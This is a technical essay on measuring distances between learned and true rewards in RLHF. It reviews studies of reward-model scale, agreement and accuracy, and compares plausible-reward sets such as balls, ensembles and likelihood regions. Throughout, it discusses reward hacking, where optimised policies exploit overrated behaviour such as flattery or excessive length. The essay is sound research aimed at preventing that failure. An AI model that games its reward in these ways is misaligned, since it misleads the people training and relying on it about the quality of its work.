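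Some training methods already rescale the reward. GRPO, a widely used algorithm, samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and usually divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This removes the reward's overall scale, but it rescales each prompt by a different factor. A prompt where the learned reward is slightly wrong about a trivial difference between responses can then influence training as much as one where the stakes are high.

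### Scale and separation in practice

Reward models differ widely in scale. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, gave ten open reward models the prompt "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and scored every token in each model's vocabulary as a response. The variance of a model's scores ranged from less than 0.001 to 12, so the largest standard deviation was more than 100 times the smallest. With the same β and no rescaling, one of these models might hardly change a policy while another overwhelmed the penalty.

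The scale of the rewards is sometimes meaningful. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the gap between two rewards implies how likely raters are to agree with the ranking, and a scale-free distance discards this information. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) tested how well the probabilities implied by rewards match the correct choices among four responses. Well-calibrated reward models tended to be accurate too, but some did well on only one measure.

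A small scale also slows training down. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, study the reward variance, which is the variance among a policy's responses to the same prompt, averaged over prompts. Its square root is the length that a centred correlation divides out. They prove that the time policy gradient training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least of order

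(reward variance)^(−1/3)

Dividing the reward by 10 divides its variance by 100, which makes this lower limit 4.6 times as long. The theorem holds for an increase in any reward, including the true one, no matter how accurately the reward model ranks responses.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters on several rewards, using a large reward model as the true reward. One reward ranked all responses perfectly but left small gaps between their scores. Training on it raised the true reward much more slowly than training on learned rewards that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. In the first couple of epochs, training on one learned reward raised the true reward more than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, learned rewards tend to stop helping sooner and can start to do harm.

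After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy (measured on both the policy's responses and others) had a correlation of 0.94 with the gain. These figures come from only a handful of rewards, and the perfectly accurate one was deliberately made hard to learn from, which helps explain the negative correlation. The experiment also doesn't test scale directly, because Razin and colleagues first put all rewards on a common scale. The remaining differences in variance reflect how well each reward separates the responses the policy is likely to give.

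The most suitable reward also depends on the policy. When Razin and colleagues trained several language models with four public reward models, the one that produced the highest true reward varied between language models. A distance measured on one language model's responses may therefore be little help in predicting the results of training a different one.

### How closely do language reward models agree?

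Few studies measure anything like an EPIC or STARC distance between language rewards. The study by Christian and colleagues avoids the problem of prompt offsets because each comparison uses a single prompt. All ten models' token rankings were positively correlated with each other, but some pairs were much more strongly correlated than others. Two models from the same developer gave their highest scores to different tokens, "LOVE" and "freedom". One gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the other mostly to fragments of computer code. The test weights every token equally, even though a language model would almost never give most of them as an answer.

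Models built on the same base model also agreed more than their benchmark rankings would predict. Christian and colleagues conclude that reward models inherit quirks from the language models they are built on. These quirks are one source of the shared errors that make agreement between models weak evidence for a small radius.

*From Constitutions to Control* (Gaebler, Isley and colleagues, 2026) turns Anthropic's constitution for Claude into a reward based on 89 separately scored criteria, and compares how it and five open reward models rank longer responses. On about 800 responses to 200 potentially harmful requests, the rank correlations were between 0.69 and 0.91 when Gemma or Qwen scored the criteria, and between 0.37 and 0.50 when GPT-OSS did. These figures are for a version of the reward whose weights can't reverse a criterion's intended direction. Agreement was lower on other kinds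 of prompts.

If we treat 0.69 and 0.91 as ordinary correlations, they correspond to Pearson distances of 0.39 and 0.21. But the correlations appear to pool responses to different prompts, so offsets between prompts could raise or lower them. The four responses to each prompt were also deliberately different, including a refusal, so they are probably easier to rank than four ordinary samples from one model. Gaebler and colleagues warn that closer agreement with existing reward models isn't always good, since those models may reward flattery.

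Close comparisons are harder for reward models. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected human ratings of different responses to the same open-ended questions. Reward model scores agreed with the ratings less among responses that people rated similarly than across the full set. Some of this drop is expected, because noise matters more when the real differences are small. But a well-trained policy mostly produces good responses, so further training relies on these close comparisons.

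Beigi and colleagues went further and trained policies on the rewards they compared. They took five known reward models, trained Llama-2-7B on each, and reconstructed the reward from the responses before and after training. They then trained a new policy on each reconstruction. The table lists the correlation between the two rewards, how much of the original reward the new policy lost compared with the original one, and how often a GPT-4 judge preferred the new policy's responses:

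| Original reward model | Correlation | Reward lost | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ultra-RM | 0.91 | 0.06 | 49.2% |
| HelpSteer2 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 48.9% |
| RM-HH | 0.89 | 0.13 | 48.5% |
| RM-Safe | 0.88 | 0.16 | 47.8% |
| ArmoRM-8B | 0.86 | 0.26 | 45.8% |

The order is the same in every column, which is the best evidence here that correlation between language rewards predicts the result of training. However, there are only five pairs, the confidence intervals for the win rates overlap, and the lost reward is in each model's own units. The reconstruction also had an unusual advantage because it learned from the fully trained policy's responses, which show the behaviour that high reward leads to. A normal reward model has to extrapolate to that behaviour. Beigi and colleagues note that two rewards can match on average and still differ where it matters most for training.

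The KL divergence results are less encouraging. On average, the new policies were 0.024 from the original ones, while the untrained model was only 0.046 away. Retraining recovered about 94% of the gain in reward but closed only about half of the gap in KL divergence, so policies with similar reward can still differ.

Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, report a STARC distance for language rewards. They trained small language models to avoid toxic text, with a toxicity classifier as the true reward, and inferred rewards from 20,000 pairs of responses from before and after training. To compute the distance, they subtract each reward's mean over all responses, rather than a separate mean for each prompt, then divide by the sum of absolute values and add up the absolute differences between the two rewards. The result ranges from 0 to 2.

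The six methods Patel and colleagues tested had distances between 0.63 and 0.85, which would correspond to correlations of about 0.80 and 0.64 if the scores were roughly normal. They write that the best classifier of toxic responses had the lowest distance, but their results table gives it a distance of 0.82, worse than the 0.69 and 0.71 of the two standard methods it was meant to improve on. A reward can thus separate toxic from harmless text well and still be far from the true reward, because classification depends only on which side of a threshold each response falls. In a separate experiment, training on one of the new rewards reduced the toxicity rate to about 6%, against 9% for a standard method and 4% for the true reward. Patel and colleagues don't report how these rates relate to the distances.

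### Accuracy as a predictor

Most evaluations of reward models use pairwise accuracy, but several recent studies have found that it predicts training results poorly. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used reward models to train policies with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and to select responses with best-of-N. Among eight strong reward models well matched to the policy, benchmark scores ranged from 55.5 to 68.5, but the PPO policies all scored between 59.5 and 60.7. The reward model with the lowest benchmark score produced the best PPO policy. Across these eight, the correlation between benchmark score and result is −0.22 for PPO and 0.35 for best-of-N. The results are so close that much of the variation may be noise. Above a certain quality, a better benchmark score may therefore make little difference.

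One explanation is that accuracy treats all mistakes as equally bad. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) argues that some wrong rankings do no harm in policy gradient training and others help. The paper proposes versions of accuracy that weight mistakes by their likely harm. For Llama, OLMo and Qwen models, these usually predicted performance better than plain accuracy did, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

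Another explanation is that a reward model can choose the right response for the wrong reason. *R-Align* (2026) studied reward models that write out a rationale before judging. Accuracy alone only weakly predicted the trained policy's performance. On one benchmark, a score that also required a sound rationale had a correlation of 0.947 with performance. A reward distance can't make this distinction because it is computed only from the scores. It could detect a bad reason only if the test included responses where that reason leads to a different score.

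A centred distance should improve on accuracy in one respect, because it accounts for the size of each mistake. But none of these studies both reports a correlation centred by prompt and then trains policies on a large set of reward models. A developer would need that test before relying on a measured radius. For now, even a centred correlation of 0.9 supports only the limited guarantees already worked out for best-of-N.

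### Agents that take several turns

When a model holds a conversation or uses tools, the procedure has to account for states and dynamics again. The state is everything that has happened so far, and the next state depends on what a person writes or a program returns, so subtracting a mean at each step is no longer enough.

Suppose a coding agent can write a plan before it writes a program, and there is no discounting. One reward gives 1 at the end for a working program. A second also gives 0.3 for writing a plan, then subtracts that 0.3 at the end. Both give every episode the same total, so they differ only by shaping. But at the first step, the second reward is higher for planning than for not planning, while the first is the same for both, so centring the rewards of each step separately makes them look different.

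Value-adjusted levelling handles this case because it counts expected later reward as well as immediate reward. But Nyanhongo and colleagues object to the difficulty of estimating values, which is especially great here because long conversations hardly ever repeat a state. EPIC needs no value function, but the reward model would have to score transitions from one conversation to an unrelated one.

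An option that takes less computation is to add up the rewards of each complete episode and subtract the average total for its starting task. Shaping then cancels, just as it does for single responses. But this method is sensitive to chance outcomes. Suppose a tool fails 20% of the time for reasons outside the agent's control. A reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure has the same average as a reward of 0.8 either way, so the two order all policies the same way. But only the first varies between episodes, so the method measures a difference that doesn't affect how the rewards order policies. Running the tool several times from the same point and averaging the results reduces this error.

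The two rewards also stop being equivalent if an update changes the tool's failure rate, so a developer has to measure the radius again whenever the tools or the users change, even if the reward model stays the same. The usual KL penalty on actions also becomes less reliable, as in the insulin simulator, because small changes add up.

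## Is the ball a defensible set of plausible rewards?

The bounds so far help only if the true reward lies in the ball, or in the closely related set of rewards with a given correlation. A developer can instead use any other collection of reward functions as the plausible set. The choice of set determines which errors they guard against and how much performance they give up to do so.

### The case for the ball

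A developer can use a ball without a theory of how the learned reward goes wrong. They have to justify a distance and a radius, but they don't have to list the features people care about or model the mistakes raters make. This matters because optimisation often finds errors that nobody has thought of. For example, people who reward cars for average speed are probably not thinking about blocked on-ramps.

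Worst cases over a ball also have simple formulas. Liu and colleagues warn that if a neural network represented the candidate rewards, there might be no formula for the worst one, and training would have to alternate between improving the policy and finding a new worst reward.

The best argument for the ball is that, according to Skalse and colleagues, a small STARC distance is both sufficient (soundness) and necessary (completeness) for low worst-case regret. Suppose that, for every reward in some other plausible set, no policy change favoured by the learned reward loses more than ε of the range of true returns. By completeness, that set fits in a ball of radius ε/L around the learned reward. By soundness, the loss for any reward in the ball is at most (U/L) · ε. Choosing a different set can therefore improve this kind of guarantee by a factor of at most U/L.

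This factor can be very large for Euclidean distances, but for a single prompt it is only 2 if the distance d is the spread of the difference between two rewards, each divided by its range. As shown earlier, U is then 1. L can be 1/2 because of two shifts in probability. The first moves probability p from the response that the learned reward underrates most to the one it overrates most, which lowers the true return by d · p more than the learned return. The second, between the best and worst responses under one of the two rewards, can stop the learned return from falling while keeping the true loss at d · p or more. The second shift never needs more probability than the first, so p can be at least 1/2 and the loss at least d/2.

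Any plausible set that guarantees a loss of at most 10% fits in a ball of radius 0.2, which guarantees a loss of at most 20%.

### Errors that are larger in some directions

A ball is equally wide in all directions, but data usually determine some parts of a reward much better than others. Suppose the reward for an answer is a weighted sum of its correctness, its formality and its use of bullet points. The three features are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, so the angle between two rewards is the angle between their lists of weights. Hardly any of the training comparisons differ in formality, so its weight is very uncertain:

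| Feature | Learned weight | Plausible weights | Weights in the ball, if correctness has weight 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| correctness | 1 | 0.95 to 1.05 | 1 |
| formality | 0 | −0.5 to 0.5 | −0.53 to 0.53 |
| bullet points | 0 | −0.05 to 0.05 | −0.53 to 0.53 |

One of the most distant plausible rewards, with weights of 0.95, 0.5 and 0.05, is 28° from the learned reward. A ball that contains it also contains rewards where the weight on bullet points is more than ten times its plausible limit. Only about 13% of the directions in the ball are plausible.

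Suppose a policy change raises correctness by one standard deviation and the use of bullet points by two. It gains 0.95 − 2 × 0.05 = 0.85 under the least favourable plausible weights, but loses 0.05 under the least favourable reward in the ball, scaled to length 1. A developer who relied on the ball would reject this change, even though it is clearly good under every plausible reward.

This is consistent with the argument from completeness, which concerns guarantees that cover every possible policy change. Changes that trade correctness for formality are risky under both sets, so ruling out large weights on bullet points barely improves the overall guarantee. The shape of the set matters when a developer judges a particular policy or looks for the policy with the best worst case.

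STARC allows any norm, so the developer could choose one that turns the ball into an ellipsoid, for example by counting differences in the bullet-point weight ten times as heavily as differences in the formality weight. The smallest ellipsoid that contains the plausible ranges and has the same proportions lets each weight deviate only 1.7 times as far as its range allows. But to choose this norm, the developer has to know which weights the data determine, and the ball was attractive mainly because it didn't require that knowledge.

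### Rewards that nobody holds

Liu and colleagues also warn that a very broad set makes policies too cautious and that its worst-case rewards may be "implausible or uninterpretable". In their own Max-Min method, the worst reward is low mainly for whatever the trained policy does more often than the reference policy. The worst reward therefore changes if training produces a different policy, but a person's values don't depend on which policy was trained.

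However, implausible rewards in the ball make a guarantee weaker than necessary, but not false. The worst reward in the ball is also less strange than it looks, because training moves a policy towards behaviour that the learned reward overrates. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) points out that overly optimistic rewards explain most examples in a well-known list of reward hacking cases.

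They suggest a more specific form for the error: the true reward is the proxy plus a correction that may only be needed on a few transitions. The correction is learned from people's comparisons of the behaviour of a policy trained on the proxy with that of a reference policy. The training loss discourages changes to episodes that the proxy already ranks correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the loss favours lowering the reward of the overrated episode over raising the reward of the other.

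A plausible set based on this picture would contain only rewards that are lower than the learned reward on a few transitions. It would be much smaller than a ball, but not necessarily safer to optimise against. In the earlier example with 10,000 responses, a 1° error that lowered the true reward of a single response caused a loss of 87%.

### Errors that many raters share

A ball can also be too small to contain the true reward. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) lists flattery and excessive length among the documented results of optimising reward models. Suppose a learned reward equals the true quality of an answer plus 0.5 times its length, where quality and length are uncorrelated and each is measured in standard deviations. The learned reward's correlation with quality is 0.89, which is a distance of 0.23. A ball of radius 0.1 around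 the learned reward allows a length weight of at most 0.2, so it excludes the true reward. A developer could easily choose a radius this small, because a test against the judgements of raters who like long answers would show no error.

A ball large enough to include this error exaggerates how much harm the error does. If quality and length are normally distributed, best-of-16 sampling with this learned reward raises quality by 1.58 standard deviations. The worst case over all rewards with the same correlation is a gain of 0.67, because the worst reward concentrates its error on the highest-scoring responses.

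One compromise is to use several small balls, for example around the learned reward minus 0, 0.25 and 0.5 times length. The worst case over all the balls is the lowest of their separate worst cases, so it is still easy to compute. The balls cover a known bias at its full size as well as small unknown errors, but someone has to list the known biases.

### Is the argument circular?

If a small STARC distance is necessary and sufficient for low regret, then assuming a small distance comes close to assuming low regret. In the single-prompt case above, a distance of at most 0.1 implies a loss of at most 10%, and a loss of at most 10% implies a distance of at most 0.2. A different distance wouldn't help, because all sound and complete distances agree up to constant factors. John Wentworth raised a similar objection to the angle ball.

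Even if a premise is equivalent to a conclusion, it can be easier to check. Nobody can measure the true return of every policy, but a developer can compare the learned reward with trusted scores on a sample of responses. With identifiability theorems, a developer can even derive a radius from assumptions about how people choose, without measuring regret.

This reply is right in principle, but the earlier trade-off remains. The distances a developer can measure from a sample have large constants in large tasks, while those with small constants depend on the single worst error. Either way, the developer lacks evidence about rare responses. The correlation under a reference policy is more transparent because it explicitly describes only ordinary behaviour.

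### Alternatives to the ball

| Plausible set | Main assumption | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| STARC ball | the radius | limits the loss from any policy change, but often weakly in large tasks |
| rewards with a given correlation | the correlation under the reference policy | a minimum gain, which shrinks as the policy moves away from the reference policy |
| likelihood region or ellipsoid | how people choose, and the form of the reward | a minimum gain, which is higher where there is more data |
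| ensemble of reward models | the true reward is one of the models or an average of them | the lowest gain under any member |
| weighted sums of known features | a complete list of features | a minimum gain, which can be much higher than for all correlated rewards |
| KL-penalised adversary | calibrated probabilities for each reward | a minimum expected reward, which falls as those probabilities become less accurate |
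| penalty on unusual responses | errors are larger on unusual responses | usually none for a real reward model |

A likelihood region contains every reward under which the observed comparisons are almost as probable as under the best fit. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (2023) gives an example where choosing a policy using this region works better than using the best fit alone. People compare one pair of actions many times and another pair, whose rewards differ by 1, only once. The single comparison favours the worse action about 27% of the time. A policy based on the best fit can then select an action whose reward is at least 1 below the best, so its expected loss stays above 0.1. The loss of a policy chosen for its worst case over a likelihood region shrinks towards zero with more data. The region is wide only in the direction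 that the single comparison measures, so the policy can still rely on the well-tested pair.

But a likelihood region doesn't protect against rater bias. Unlike a ball with a fixed radius, it shrinks as comparisons accumulate, closing in on the reward that best explains the raters' choices. If raters like flattery, that reward is higher for flattery, and with enough data the region excludes the true reward.

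### Penalties on unusual responses

Near the best fit, a likelihood region is roughly an ellipsoid. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use this to justify a penalty for language models. They treat the reward as a weighted sum of features h that the reward model computes internally, with plausible weights in an ellipsoid around the fitted weights θ. The lowest plausible reward for a response is then

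θ · h − √B · √(hᵀΣ⁻¹h)

where B sets the size of the ellipsoid and Σ describes how the features vary and correlate. The second square root is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how unusual the features are. In practice, Miao and colleagues measure it from the average features of the model's responses before reinforcement learning, and tune the strength of the penalty instead of deriving it from B.

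They call this penalty equivalent to optimising for the worst case, but the derivation lets the adversary choose a different reward for each response, even though there is only one true reward. The penalty is therefore more pessimistic than the ellipsoid requires. Suppose a policy alternates between two responses whose features deviate from the average in exactly opposite ways. The policy's mean features equal the average, so no reward in the ellipsoid gives it a lower return than a response with average features, yet both responses receive the full penalty. Gadot and colleagues criticised the same kind of excess caution in robust methods that find the worst case separately for each state.

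Miao and colleagues found that hacked responses were unusual across four language models and 15 datasets. However, they asked GPT-4 to label a response as hacked if it was repetitive, overcautious or off topic. A flattering answer may be none of these, and needn't be unusual. The pattern appeared only with their own type of reward model, which compresses its features to remove information irrelevant to preferences. When they added the penalty to this reward model, Llama2-7B's responses won 28% of comparisons on helpfulness prompts, lost 24% and tied the rest. On harmlessness prompts, they won 39% and lost 16%.

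Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply a similar idea to best-of-N. They object to methods that keep the whole distribution of responses close to the original, because these penalise all unusual responses alike, including good ones. Instead, they train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses, and subtract its prediction error from each response's score. With 512 samples per question on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, selecting by the reward model alone gave a correct answer 71.5% of the time, and selecting by the penalised score gave one 81.1% of the time. When the small network was trained to predict a random network's features instead, accuracy was 74.9%, compared with 81.0% for the reward model's features at the same penalty strength.

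On a harder benchmark, BigBench-Hard, selecting answers by the reward model alone gave a correct answer 1.7% of the time, compared with 11.0% for the combined score and 22.1% for the penalty alone. The reward model was so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most typical answer worked better. These are large improvements, but the theorem covers only a simplified linear setting and doesn't limit the loss for a real reward model.

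### Ensembles and KL-penalised adversaries

An ensemble replaces the ball with a handful of reward models. Returns are linear in rewards, so a policy's lowest return under any member is also its lowest under any weighted average of the members. This guarantee fails if all members share an error. Suppose five models have a common error with a standard deviation of 0.5 and separate errors with a standard deviation of 0.1. The lowest of their five scores is on average 0.12 below their mean, which is far too little to offset the common error.

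Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, states the necessary assumption that the expected size of the error is bounded by a function that increases with disagreement among models and among human annotators. This assumption fails if the models and annotators all favor flattery, because the error then occurs without disagreement. Singha reports up to 93.6% fewer hacking incidents, but the annotators were simulated.

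Experiments don't clearly favour the worst case over the average. Miao and colleagues found that training a policy on the lowest score from an ensemble of reward models worked better than training on the average for Llama2-7B, but worse for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Hahami and colleagues cite a finding from *Helping or Herding?* that the lowest score can do worse than the average if the ensemble is too small or its members are too similar.

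They also show how the two rules are related. An ensemble gives each response a probability distribution over rewards. An adversary may replace this distribution with a less favourable one, but pays β times the KL divergence between the two. The worst case is

cautious reward = −β · ln(average of e^(−reward/β))

For a normal distribution this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2β. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a suspicious response a score of 1 and two give it −1, so the mean is 0.6 and the variance 0.64:

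| β | Cautious reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| 0.1 | −0.84 | −2.60 |

A large β gives almost the average, and a small β approaches the lowest score. The simpler formula on the right fails for small β, where it falls below every score in the ensemble.

This method has no sharp boundary between plausible and implausible rewards. If the correct distribution has a KL divergence of k from the ensemble's, the expected true reward is at least the cautious reward minus β · k. But if no member gives a response its true score, k can be infinite, so this method can't cover errors that all members share either. The probabilities must also be well calibrated. Hahami and colleagues consider this difficult with standard training because it records a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label. With five models, the estimated variance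 has a typical relative error of 71%. Hahami and colleagues derive these results without testing them in training.

### Weighted sums of known features

Liu and colleagues also tested a narrower set in two of their environments. It contains only rewards that have the assumed correlation with the proxy and are weighted sums of known features, with no negative weights. For traffic, the features were speed, acceleration and the distance between cars. They evaluated the original Max-Min policy on this set, and trained another policy, Linear Max-Min, specifically for it. The table gives worst-case returns in standard deviations, where the reference policy's is zero:

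| Environment and policy | All correlated rewards | Sums of proxy's features | Sums of true reward's features |
|---|---|---|---|
| traffic, Max-Min | −268 | −0.06 | −0.06 |
| traffic, Linear Max-Min | −11,900 | 0.20 | −0.12 |
| pandemic, Max-Min | −63 | −1.11 | −1.11 |
| pandemic, Linear Max-Min | −682,000 | 0.65 | −0.17 |

The values in the first column are unreliable, as discussed earlier, but the contrast is still large. For traffic, almost all of the pessimism about the Max-Min policy comes from rewards that are not weighted sums of the three features. Linear Max-Min also has a positive worst case over the narrower set, so it is better than the reference policy under every reward in that set.

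This guarantee depends on having the right features. Once the set includes the features that the proxies lack (commuting time for traffic and political cost for the pandemic), both worst cases become negative. The policy trained without assumptions about features then does better for traffic, but Linear Max-Min still does better for the pandemic, where it also has the higher true return (−9.90 against −11.01).

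Good features are hard to find in many tasks. Liu and colleagues didn't apply this method to insulin control, where choosing the right health measures takes medical expertise, or to the language model, whose proxy was a single score. Features taken from inside a reward model are one option for language, but they may miss the same things the reward model misses.

### Tests for a proposed set

No shape is best for every task, but one way to test whether a particular set is defensible is to check whether it contains trusted rewards that other people built independently, with different raters and a different base model. For example, the constitution-based reward of Gaebler and colleagues was at least roughly 0.2 from each of the five open reward models in their comparison, so a ball of radius 0.1 around it would exclude all five. A developer who uses that ball should be able to explain why all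 five are wrong, although their exclusion doesn't prove that the true reward is also outside the ball.

Passing this test with a few rewards isn't strong evidence. If ten independent rewards all lie in the set, up to 26% of such rewards could still lie outside it, at 95% confidence. Lowering this figure to 5% takes 59 rewards, all in the set. The developer should also test versions of the learned reward with known biases removed, such as the one without a preference for length.

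A set large enough to pass that test may be too large to guarantee anything, so another test is whether its bound is non-trivial for the intended policy. With 10,000 equally weighted responses, a ball of radius 0.2 doesn't limit the loss from arbitrary policy changes. A set can still pass for milder optimisation. If the correlation under the reference policy is 0.69 and scores are normally distributed within each prompt, best-of-3 guarantees a gain of 0.37 standard deviations, but with 12 or more samples no gain is guaranteed.

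The developer can also check whether the worst-case reward resembles a real failure. In the pandemic simulator, the worst reward for the Linear Max-Min policy puts a weight of 0.97 on political cost, which the proxy leaves out. For traffic, it puts the most weight on commuting time, which gets longer when cars block the ramps. The method may have rescaled and mixed the features these weights refer to, so the weights are only a rough guide. The worst reward could reveal these failures only after Liu and colleagues had added the missing features to the set.

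For a language model, the developer could list the responses that the worst-case reward marks down most and ask experts whether a reasonable person might agree with the low scores. If the experts recognise a real problem, such as flattery, the developer should fix the learned reward before optimising it further. If the low scores look arbitrary, the set is probably too broad or has the wrong shape, and a narrower one might allow a better policy. But experts can dismiss a real failure because they have never seen it before, so a strange worst case is a reason to collect trusted judgements on those responses before excluding that reward from the set.
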